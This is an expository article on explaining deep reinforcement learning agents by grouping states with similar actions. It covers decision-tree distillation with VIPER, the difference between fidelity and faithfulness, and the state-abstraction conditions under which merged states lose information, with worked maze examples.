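# Explaining deep reinforcement learning by similarity of actions, and how such explanations mislead

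## Policies, states and what it means to group states by action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have trained agents to play Go and Atari games, control robots and manage computer networks. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, which outputs an action without a reason for it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to explain agents' actions, or how to build agents whose rules people can read from the start.

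One large family of methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning groups situations in which the agent acts similarly and shows these groups to a person. The groups may be the leaves of a decision tree, the nodes of a graph, the states of a small state machine or sets of matching examples. They can accurately describe what the agent does but still mislead people about why it does it.

### States, actions and values

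At each time step the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose its action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $\pi(s)=a$, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability that depends on the state, $\pi(a\mid s)$.

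A good move may pay off only much later, so researchers work with two forecasts. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total future reward expected from $s$ when the agent simply follows the policy. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give recursive formulas for both, which come to this:

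$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as 0.729.

In state F of a simple maze game, there is food to the right and nothing to the left, so moving right has a Q-value of 1 and moving left has a Q-value of 0. In state G, a ghost is approaching from the left and the way right is clear. Moving right has a Q-value of 0, because the agent escapes but gains nothing, and moving left has a Q-value of −10. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value moves right in both states. The value of each state is then the Q-value of moving right, which is 1 in F and 0 in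 G.

For a game this small, the whole policy fits in a table where anyone can look up a move. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a table won't work for large or continuous state spaces, so a neural network has to compute the action instead. The agents in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) play Ms. Pac-Man from four stacked video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, choosing among nine actions based on 28,224 numbers. *ReShap* compresses each input to 16 features and fits a decision tree to the agent's moves. For one agent, the tree first splits on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, a rule that a person can follow without knowing what feature 13 represents.

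Networks also differ in what they output. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common training method, produces a network that outputs action probabilities, so anyone who wants Q-values for such an agent has to estimate them separately.

### Sorting states into groups

Researchers call a grouping of states a state abstraction. Abel (2022), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function

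$$\phi: S\to S_\phi$$

that maps each true state to an abstract state. His example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position makes no difference to the best move, so $\phi$ can drop it and keep only the distance along the hall. Grouping by action alone would go further. The best move is "forward" everywhere, so the whole hallway would become one abstract state, and the distance to the exit would disappear from the description.

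An abstraction can constrain an agent or describe it. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) constrains the agent by making all states in a group share one set of action probabilities. Where the groups are too coarse, the agent has to randomize and may stall. An explanation describes the agent without changing it, so a bad grouping doesn't harm the agent's performance but does mislead the person who reads the explanation.

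Grouping methods make up a modest share of the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which has the same title as the survey by Milani and colleagues, covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. Of these, 88 produce a readable policy. In 54 the agent learns the readable policy directly, and the other 34 fit a readable copy, called a surrogate, to an opaque policy. Most surrogates are decision trees (17) or graphs (9). Cheng and colleagues instead classify methods by whether they point to important input features, critical moments, influential training data or the structure of the model itself. The phrase "similarity of actions" comes from *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022), which contrasts it with grouping states by where the policy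 tends to lead.

### How alike is alike?

"Acts alike" can mean several things, and methods differ in which one they use. The loosest criterion asks only for the same action now. States $x$ and $y$ belong together when the policy's most probable action is the same in both:

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid x)=\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid y)$$

For a deterministic policy, two states $x$ and $y$ are in the same group when $\pi(x)=\pi(y)$. From a state's group, a reader can see what the agent will do next. F and G are both in the group labelled "right".

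A finer criterion compares the action probabilities. The usual measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences, and two states count as alike when it stays under some threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$TV(x,y)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi(a\mid y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Comparing action probabilities shows how firmly the agent prefers its action. Suppose it goes right with probability 0.51 in one state and 0.99 in another, and otherwise goes left. The top action is the same in both states, but the distance is 0.48, so a strict threshold separates them. However, the criterion is strictly tighter than "same action now" only at $\varepsilon=0$. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for "right" are only 0.02 apart but give different top actions, so even a small positive threshold can group states whose top actions differ.

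Whether F and G are grouped together depends on how the agent turns Q-values into probabilities. If it always takes the best action, "right" has probability 1 in both states and the distance between them is 0. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) considers, among other rules, grouping states by a Boltzmann distribution, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Under that rule, "right" has probability of about 0.73 in F and 0.99995 in G, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them. But this separation reflects the size of the stakes, not ghosts. If the food were worth 10 instead of 1, the Q-values would be 10 and 0 in F, and still 0 and −10 in G. The Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the gap between the Q-values, so they would be identical in both states, and F and G would be grouped together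 again.

The strictest criterion looks at all future steps as well. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a distance that refers to itself:

$$d(x,y)=TV(x,y)+\gamma\,\mathcal W_1(d)\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,P^\pi(\cdot\mid y)\big)$$

The added term compares where the agent goes next. $P^\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution over next states when the agent follows its policy from $x$, and $\mathcal W_1(d)$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a game without chance, each state has one successor, and the formula becomes a sum over time steps, $\sum_t\gamma^t\,TV(x_t,y_t)$. Agarwal and colleagues use the optimal policy here because they want to help agents cope with new environments.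 To explain a particular agent, one uses that agent's own policy instead. If two states are within $\varepsilon$ on this distance, their immediate action probabilities are also within $\varepsilon$, because neither term can be negative.

Their test task shows why it helps to compare future actions as well as current ones. A block moves toward an obstacle with two actions, "right" and "jump", and must jump at an exact distance from it. Each successful run contains a single jump, so grouping frames by current action alone puts nearly all of them in the "right" group. A frame one step before the jump and a frame three steps before it would both be in that group, but their future actions differ at two steps, first when the nearer block jumps and again when the farther one does. With $\gamma=0.9$, the distance between them is $0.9+0.729=1.629$. Two frames with the obstacle equally far away but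 the floor at different heights have a distance of 0, as they should, because the floor's height doesn't affect when to jump. Groups based on this distance let a reader predict the whole sequence of actions.

They still don't separate F from G. If the agent turns right in both states and then makes the same sequence of moves, every term in the sum is 0. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave rewards out of the distance because the same behavior can earn different rewards, and different behavior can earn the same reward. That is sensible for transferring a skill to a new environment, but it is a real drawback for explanation, because an agent can make the same moves whether it is running to food or from a ghost.

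*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) argues that decision trees fitted only to actions are insufficient for answering many reasonable questions about an agent's performance and dynamics. Its tree scores each split on similarity in the action, in the estimated state value and in how the state is changing, with adjustable weights. Any weight on value would favor separating F (value 1) from G (value 0). But if G had one pellet at the end of its escape route, its value would also be 1, ignoring discounting, and value would no longer favor separating the two.

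### Three things "why" can mean

A person who asks why the agent moved right in G may want to know which inputs the choice depends on, what outcome it leads to, or what training rewarded. Here, the choice depends on the ghost's position, moving right leads to safety, and training penalized getting caught. Milani and colleagues categorize explanations in roughly the same way, by whether they concern the features behind a single action, long-term behavior, or the training process and its rewards.

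The three answers are easy to confuse in G because they fit together. But an agent that trained only in mazes with food on the right could learn to go right regardless of what it sees. In an empty maze, it would still go right. That choice would depend on no input and lead to no food, so only the training would explain it.

To find out which inputs matter, one has to intervene by changing one part of the environment or the input and checking whether the action changes. Removing the ghost from G makes moving left worth 0, the same as moving right, so the agent may go either way, and adding a single pellet on the left would make it go left. Removing a ghost changes nothing in F, where right is still worth 1 and left 0. Removing the food can change the action in F but not in G. The agent therefore has different reasons for moving right in the two states, and a person who knows only the group's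 label, "right", cannot tell which edit to the maze would change the agent's move.

This reasoning assumes that the network has learned to respond to ghosts and food. Q-values describe what happens in the game, but they don't show which pixels the network uses to get its answer. An agent could have accurate Q-values in G while depending on something else that accompanies ghosts. The only way to find out is to carry out the intervention on the actual agent.

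A list of which action goes with which state doesn't show how those actions affect the outcome. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) treats finding which actions contributed most to a result as a fundamental obstacle to explaining a policy, and addresses it by adding random changes to the agent's actions and recording their effect on the total reward. *BXRL* (2026), a proposal for explaining whatever behavior a user specifies, acknowledges the same limit. Its motivating cases include traffic accidents, but it defines behavior only by how likely the agent is to take each action, not by the consequences.

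Observers can sometimes infer what training rewarded from an agent's behavior, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes this technique as requiring both the policy and knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. Grouping states by action provides at most the policy, so it is not enough on its own to infer the reward.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

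Most papers on surrogates report fidelity, meaning how often the explanation predicts the action the policy takes. Qian and colleagues use the standard formula, where $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, $S$ here is the set of states checked and the bracket counts 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise:

$$F(\hat\pi,\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb 1\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

Their results show two ways that fidelity, the share of states in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent, can mislead. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it trivially and the agreement meant nothing. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a decision tree agreed with a DQN agent in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but when the surrogates controlled the spacecraft, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's reward and the logistic regression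 198.4%. Fidelity counts every state equally, although a few mistakes near the ground can reduce the reward more than many mistakes higher up. Fidelity also depends on the test conditions. *xSRL* (2024), which explains agents with graphs, reports that the share of matching actions for one agent fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered.

Faithfulness is a different property. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. For a policy, this means how correctly the explanation identifies what the choice depends on. The literature uses the two words loosely, and Cheng and colleagues treat them under one heading. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that lets people infer one from the other, which is that two models make the same predictions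 if and only if they reason the same way.

That assumption is false, as a small example shows. Suppose that in every recorded game the ghost casts a shadow one cell below itself, and that the network depends only on the shadow. An explanation with the rule "ghost on the left, so move right" predicts every recorded move, so its fidelity is 1. But if we erase the ghost and keep the shadow, the agent still moves right.

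Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation of a classifier can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading, meaning that it hides inputs its readers would object to. This is possible when inputs are correlated, because the explanation can replace the hidden inputs with others that carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani also built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then a high-fidelity explanation that mentioned neither and cited things like previous jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation than when they saw the classifier's real rules.

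Agents trained by reinforcement learning can have the same problem. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studies policies that choose the same action in every state but differ in which inputs influence them most. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) notes that identical trajectories can come from different internal processing. An explanation computed from actions alone is the same for all such policies, so it cannot be correct about all of them if they depend on different inputs.

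Low fidelity counts against an explanation, since one that predicts the wrong moves is unlikely to describe how the agent chooses the right ones. High fidelity only removes that objection. A more direct test, which Cheng and colleagues report as common practice, is to remove the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. This intervention is a clear improvement on counting matches, but the size of the drop depends both on how much the agent's choice relies on what was removed and on how much reward a wrong choice loses. If the ghost is hidden from the agent in G, a wrong move reduces the reward by 10, whereas if the food is hidden in F, a wrong move reduces it by only 1, although the choice may depend on the food just as completely.

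It can be reasonable to accept an explanation that is less than fully faithful. Bewley and Lawry concede that studying an agent purely from outside is inherently limited, but defend it as useful for checking performance when the internals are inaccessible or nobody understands them. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They want researchers to measure instead how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and regions of the input. In the maze, a group that contains only food states could be labelled "right, toward the food" and be faithful for those states, even if the same tree is wrong about the ghosts.

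## Decision trees that copy a trained network's actions

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions. Each question compares one input with a threshold (for example, "Is the ghost at most three cells away?"), and each endpoint, or leaf, gives an action. A leaf therefore groups states in which the tree takes the same action, and the path to it gives the conditions for belonging to the group. Those conditions are not necessarily the network's reasons for the action, though they are easy to read that way.

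*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for training a decision tree to copy a trained network's actions. It needs the network, a simulator of the environment and, ideally, the network's Q-values.

### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER repeats the same five steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. The current tree plays several games. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
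2. VIPER records every state that comes up and labels it with the action the network would take there.
3. It adds these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. It draws a new sample from the data, picking states more often if a mistake there could be costly.
5. It fits a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time and always picks the question that best separates the actions.

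At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

A simpler approach, behavior cloning, records only the network's own games and fits a tree to them. But if the network always stays three cells away from ghosts, its games don't show what to do when a ghost is one cell away, so a tree that drifts closer after a small mistake has to act without any data. VIPER also lets the tree play and adds the states it reaches to the data, along with the network's action in each one. This idea comes from an earlier algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

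*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that DAgger works better than behavior cloning. The study copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, and DAgger did better on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. But DAgger also affects what the finished tree explains, because part of the tree describes how the network would act in situations that the network never gets into by itself.

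### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

In step 4, VIPER picks each state with a probability proportional to this weight, where $\pi$ is the network's policy:

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V^\pi(s)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

VIPER weights each state by the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action. For state F, with food to the right, the weight is 1 − 0 = 1. For state G, with a ghost approaching from the left, it is 0 − (−10) = 10. If F and G are equally common in the data, VIPER draws G ten times as often as F.

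This matters most when a tree is too small to match the network in every state. Suppose one leaf contains one state like G and five states with food on the left and nothing on the right. The network goes right in the first and left in the other five. If every state counts equally, "left" wins by five to one and the tree runs into the ghost. With the weights, "right" wins by 10 to 5, and the tree misses some food instead.

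Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show that counting the states where two policies disagree can be a very poor way to judge a copy. Under the best policy, the agent walks left and, one cell before the end, steps down to a prize. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best one in only one state but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a prize at the other end that is nearly as large.

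The weight is still only a rough guide. It is based on the worst possible mistake, so a state with one fatal move gets a high weight even if the tree only ever confuses two harmless ones. Many networks output action probabilities and no Q-values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability. If the probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, the gaps between the logarithms equal the gaps between the Q-values, and F and G again get weights of 1 and 10. Otherwise, a network can give one action a very high probability even where the choice matters little, and the weight will reflect that probability more than the importance of the choice.

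The weights influence which states the tree classifies correctly, but they don't appear in the tree. F and G can still end up in the same leaf, which is labeled only "right".

### What the trees were for

The 2018 experiments gave these results:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (keep a pole upright on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle against a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
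| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. Without the weights, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. The name VIPER stands for "Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction". In toy Pong, they used a logic solver to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a losing case, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss it. Adding one question to the top of the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle slightly. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each proof took at most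 about five seconds.

The network didn't lose in that case, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would lose in others. So a proof about the tree doesn't prove anything about the network, even when the two have the same score.

A tree can copy a network's actions even if the tree's conditions aren't the network's reasons, and in some of the experiments they probably weren't. The cart-pole tree tests only one of four inputs, but the network may still use the other three. In Atari Pong, the network received images, while the tree received a few numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle. If the network had used the opponent's paddle to choose its actions, as a later Pong agent did, no tree built from those numbers could have shown it.

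### How well distilled trees play

In recent evaluations, copying worked on easy tasks but was unreliable on harder ones. Kohler and colleagues found that their simplified policies almost always matched the original networks on classic control tasks but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Trees tended to do better than the other simplified policies on Atari games whose inputs were lists of objects instead of pixels, and small networks did better on classic control. None of the simplified policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe.

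*DiPRL* (2026) compared its own method of learning readable policies with VIPER. VIPER's trees matched a PPO network on cart-pole, but on DoorKey, where the agent has to unlock a door, they scored 0.55 and the network scored 0.97. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as the networks they copied on most tasks, but much worse on two simulated running robots.

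Results on LunarLander differ in almost every paper. In *DiPRL*, VIPER's tree scored 164 and the network scored 283, while the tree in the pruning paper did much better than its network, possibly because the network had overfitted. Qian and colleagues report that a tree kept 81.8% of a PPO agent's reward on LunarLander, a much larger share than their tree for a DQN agent kept. In Ms. Pac-Man, their trees matched the reward of both kinds of agent almost exactly. Such results depend heavily on which network is copied and how, so a good score for one agent is weak evidence that a tree will do well for another.

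Small copying errors can also add up over time. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to agents with continuous actions, found that rules with a smaller average error didn't always earn more reward, because the deviations can lead the agent to different states.

### The best small tree may not be a copy

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) introduces OMDT, a method that searches directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward, instead of imitating another policy. Vos and Verwer limited trees to seven questions and eight leaves and compared OMDT with VIPER, which copied an exactly solved optimal policy. After two hours of computing, OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 problems.

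Imitation can waste a small tree's leaves on states the tree never reaches. This happened in one of the problems with the largest differences in score, where an agent must cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 cells without falling into holes. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for optimal play, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT scored 0.68. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there. But VIPER's simpler tree never got that far, and its remaining leaves were too few to avoid the holes on the left-hand side.

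OMDT needs a complete description of the environment and a lot of computing time. In tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it scored only 0.43 against VIPER's 0.80. Later methods have made direct search more practical. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) broke the search into smaller steps and was tested on problems with up to 7,958 states. On one with 4,093 states, it improved a quick OMDT solution to a score of 0.64, while OMDT alone reached 0.05 in an hour. Without that initial solution, SPOT's score stayed near 0. For a problem with 1.5 million states, *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) shrank an existing tree by 90% and lost only 1% of the optimal performance.

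Another option is to train the tree itself by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SYMPOL. Trees normally can't be trained by small adjustments, because a tiny change to the threshold in a yes-or-no question usually doesn't change the tree's output. SYMPOL uses the yes-or-no questions to choose actions but treats them as smooth when it calculates how to adjust them. Its trees have about 50 nodes on average. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable policies on control tasks.

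These methods make better small controllers, but their trees don't explain any network. On the frozen lake, the tree that performs better does so partly because it no longer imitates the original policy.

### From the network's actions to its reasons

Researchers use distilled trees to explain networks. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains trees with about 1,800 questions each to copy a team of agents. It reports that 18% of the questions concern the distance to the nearest target and 12% concern how many other agents are in communication, and calls these figures "an interpretable audit trail for controller behavior". That description assumes that if a tree predicts the network's actions, its questions concern the things the network responds to.

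The network that responds only to the ghost's shadow is a counterexample. Suppose it goes right if the shadow is on the left, and otherwise goes left. One tree fitted to its moves asks about the ghost and another asks about the shadow:

| Ghost on left | Shadow on left | In the data | Network | Ghost tree | Shadow tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | right | right |
| no | no | yes | left | left | left |
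| yes | no | no | left | right | left |
| no | yes | no | right | left | right |

Both trees are the same size and have a fidelity of 1 on the data, but only the shadow tree tests the same condition as the network. Nothing in VIPER favors the shadow tree. CART gives the two questions the same score because they separate the recorded actions equally well. The weights don't separate them either, because each weight applies to a whole state, and the ghost and shadow agree in every state. More games don't help as long as every ghost still has its shadow.

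The wrong tree can even have higher fidelity. Suppose the software that turns images into the tree's inputs misreads the shadow in 1% of frames. The network works directly from the image, so it isn't affected. The shadow tree now has a fidelity of 0.99 and the ghost tree still has 1, so VIPER would choose the ghost tree.

Bastani, who led the work on VIPER, also ran a bail experiment with Lakkaraju that shows how much the choice of inputs can affect readers' trust. They wrote three sets of rules to explain the same classifier, with fidelities of 97.3%, 98.9% and 98.2%. Only the second mentioned race and gender. Of the participants who saw it, 10% trusted the classifier, compared with 70% and 88% for the other two. Lakkaraju and Bastani chose the inputs deliberately, which VIPER doesn't do, but their result shows that explanations with nearly equal fidelity can be very different.

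The two trees in the table differ only in states that aren't in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact agreement on every possible input. Exact agreement would include the last two rows and rule out the ghost tree, but it is very hard to establish. Even checking whether one tree is equivalent to a collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It is much easier to erase the ghost, keep the shadow and see what the network does.

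Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out which action the tree would choose and how much they trusted it. This measures whether people can follow the tree, which they could do perfectly even if the network used completely different conditions to choose its actions.

### One reason in many leaves, several reasons in one leaf

Even when a tree has the right inputs, its leaves may not match reasons one to one. Suppose a network runs away whenever the ghost is nearer than the food, and each can be between 1 and 10 steps away. A person would call that one reason. But a tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed number can't compare the two distances directly, so it needs several leaves to copy this behavior exactly.

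Each leaf of the tree covers a rectangle of ghost and food distances. A rectangle that contains both "ghost 3, food 4" and "ghost 6, food 7" also contains "ghost 6, food 4", where the network doesn't run. So the nine cases where the ghost is one step closer than the food, from "ghost 1, food 2" to "ghost 9, food 10", need nine different leaves. By the same argument, the ten cases where the distances are equal need ten more. The smallest tree that copies the network exactly has 19 leaves and 18 questions. One of its leaves gives the action "run" when the food is more than 4 steps away and the ghost is more than 3 but at most 4.

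This also makes it risky to count questions, as the multi-agent paper does. An input can appear often because the network relies on it a lot, or because the tree needs many thresholds to approximate a simple comparison. If distances went up to 20, the tree would need 38 questions to express the same reason. Oblique trees, whose questions can combine several inputs, would need only one, but people generally find them harder to read.

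The opposite problem occurs when the network takes the same action for different reasons. Suppose the data contain states like F, states like G, and states with a ghost on the right, where the network goes left. One question, "is there a ghost on the right?", predicts every action. F and G both end up in the "no" leaf, although the network goes right for food in one and to escape in the other. Even if G has ten times the weight of F, CART stops there, because all the states in the leaf have the same action and another question couldn't improve the prediction.

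*ReasonX* (2026), a tool for questioning explanations, gives each leaf a fidelity, which is the estimated probability that the original model gives the same answer as the tree there. This helps identify leaves where the tree is unreliable. But the leaf containing F and G would have a fidelity of 1, so the measure can't show that the leaf mixes two reasons.

### When the tree replaces the network

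The best defence of distilled trees is that people can use them instead of the network. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend VIPER to teams of agents and measure how well the trees perform, because they intend to deploy the trees rather than the networks. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a tree to a policy for running a busy language-model service, so that engineers can implement each leaf as a simple rule.

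The argument about the ghost and shadow no longer applies when the tree controls the agent. An agent controlled by the ghost tree does respond to the ghost, regardless of what the network would have done. The path through the tree shows which inputs were checked, and changing only the other inputs can't change the action.

The path can still include conditions that the decision doesn't depend on. In the leaf for running described above, the condition that the ghost is more than 3 steps away is unnecessary, because the tree's answer would also be to run if the ghost were closer. *ReasonX* describes how to remove such conditions by looking for a smallest set of input values that guarantees the tree's answer whatever the other inputs are. In this example, the two distances are enough.

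The defence also has drawbacks. The tree may earn less reward than the network, and its tests are only as clear as its inputs. A tree that tests "feature 13" of an image still depends on a network to compute that feature. The defence doesn't apply if the network stays in control and the tree is used only to explain it.

A deployed tree also doesn't show the purpose of its actions. Xiong and colleagues present a tree for a tiger chasing an antelope on a 5 by 5 grid, with eight leaves that cover all 625 states. They describe some of its rules as cornering the antelope or blocking its escape. The positions in the tree do determine the tiger's move, but "cornering" is an interpretation, since the tree contains only positions and moves. Testing whether waiting near the wall helps the tiger would require making it do something else there and counting how often it still catches the antelope.

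## Compressing the state space by merging states with the same best action

VIPER sorts states into groups by testing their inputs. Researchers have also merged states directly, usually to help an agent learn faster by giving it fewer situations to learn about. For example, a large part of a maze could be treated as a single state if the best move is the same throughout it. Research on when such merging is safe is also useful for explanation, because it shows what information each kind of group loses.

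### Five kinds of groups

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of groups of states. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment's states, actions and rewards, and of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The table gives the condition for each kind of group and what the paper proves about two ways of finding a policy. Planning computes a policy from a complete description of the environment, while Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. A star marks the best possible policy and its values.

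| Groups | Two states can share a group only if they have the same | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{model}$ | reward for every action, and probability of reaching each group after it | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | Q-value for every action, under every policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | Q-value for every action, under the best policy | finds a best policy | finds a best policy |
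| $\phi_{a^*}$ | best action and value of that action | finds a best policy | may never settle on fixed values, but still ranks a best action first |
| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | best action | can find a worse policy | can settle on a worse policy |

Any grouping that meets one of these conditions also meets all the conditions below it. The lower rows therefore allow larger groups, which keep less information.

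In the maze states F (food on the right) and G (a ghost coming from the left), moving right is the best action, but it is worth more in F, so only $\phi_{\pi^*}$ allows them to merge. If there were a pellet on G's escape route, moving right would be worth the same in both, ignoring discounting, and $\phi_{a^*}$ would also allow the merge. But $\phi_{Q^*}$ would still separate them, because moving left is worth 0 in F and −10 in G.

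Walsh, Li and Littman give an example with more variables in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An agent walks around a grid while the game also tracks a color and a counter, both stored as numbers. Two extra actions raise these numbers. Raising the counter always costs 1, while raising the color costs more the higher the color already is. $\phi_{Q^*}$ groups need the color and both grid coordinates. $\phi_{a^*}$ groups don't need the color, because it only changes the cost of an action that the agent shouldn't take. $\phi_{\pi^*}$ groups need only the horizontal coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

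Even under the strictest condition, merging states can lose information about which inputs led to a choice. Suppose another state is the same as G, except that it has a pit on the left instead of a ghost. In both states, moving left gives a reward of −10 and ends the game, and moving right leads to the same empty corridor. All five conditions allow these states to merge, because every action has the same consequences in both. But making it safe to move left would require removing the ghost in G and filling in the pit in the other state.

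### Why the agent goes left

A small example shows what goes wrong when groups preserve only the best action. An agent starts in state S. Going left costs 1 and leads to X, while going right is free and leads to Y. In X, action $a$ earns 10, and in Y it earns 0. Action $b$ earns −1 in both. The game then ends, so there is no need for discounting. The best action is $a$ in both X and Y, and the values of the two moves from S are:

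$$Q^*(S,\text{left})=-1+10=9,\qquad Q^*(S,\text{right})=0+0=0$$

Now suppose X and Y become one group, M. A planner needs a single reward for taking $a$ in M, which is a weighted average of 10 and 0. If X has weight $w$, this reward is $10w$, and the values become:

$$Q(S,\text{left})=-1+10w,\qquad Q(S,\text{right})=10w$$

Now going right looks better by 1, regardless of the weight. The agent goes right and earns 0 instead of 9. If $a$ earned 1,000 in X instead of 10, the groups would be the same, but the mistake would make the agent earn 999 less.

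Grouping states with nearly equal Q-values limits this kind of loss. If each action's Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within a group, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives a maximum loss of $2\varepsilon R_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. This limit is loose ($200\,\varepsilon R_{max}$ when $\gamma=0.9$), but it shrinks to zero as the Q-values within each group become equal.

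Q-learning makes the same mistake as the planner. After each move, it adjusts its estimate for that move toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s'),a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\phi(s')$ is the group the agent has reached. Both moves from S lead to M, so both get credit for the 10 that the agent earns only in X. The agent then goes right more often and collects more of its experience of M in Y. If it goes left in only 5% of games, its estimate for $a$ in M averages about 0.5, so going left looks worth −0.5 and going right looks worth 0.5.

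The agent can still play well with these groups, though. The policy "left in S, $a$ in M" earns 9, and a method that tries out whole policies and compares their total rewards would find it. Walsh and colleagues also note that such methods may still work with $\phi_{\pi^*}$ groups. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists these groups as losing no value but also warns that they don't always preserve the best policy. These statements are consistent because the groups can always represent a best policy, but planning on them may not find it.

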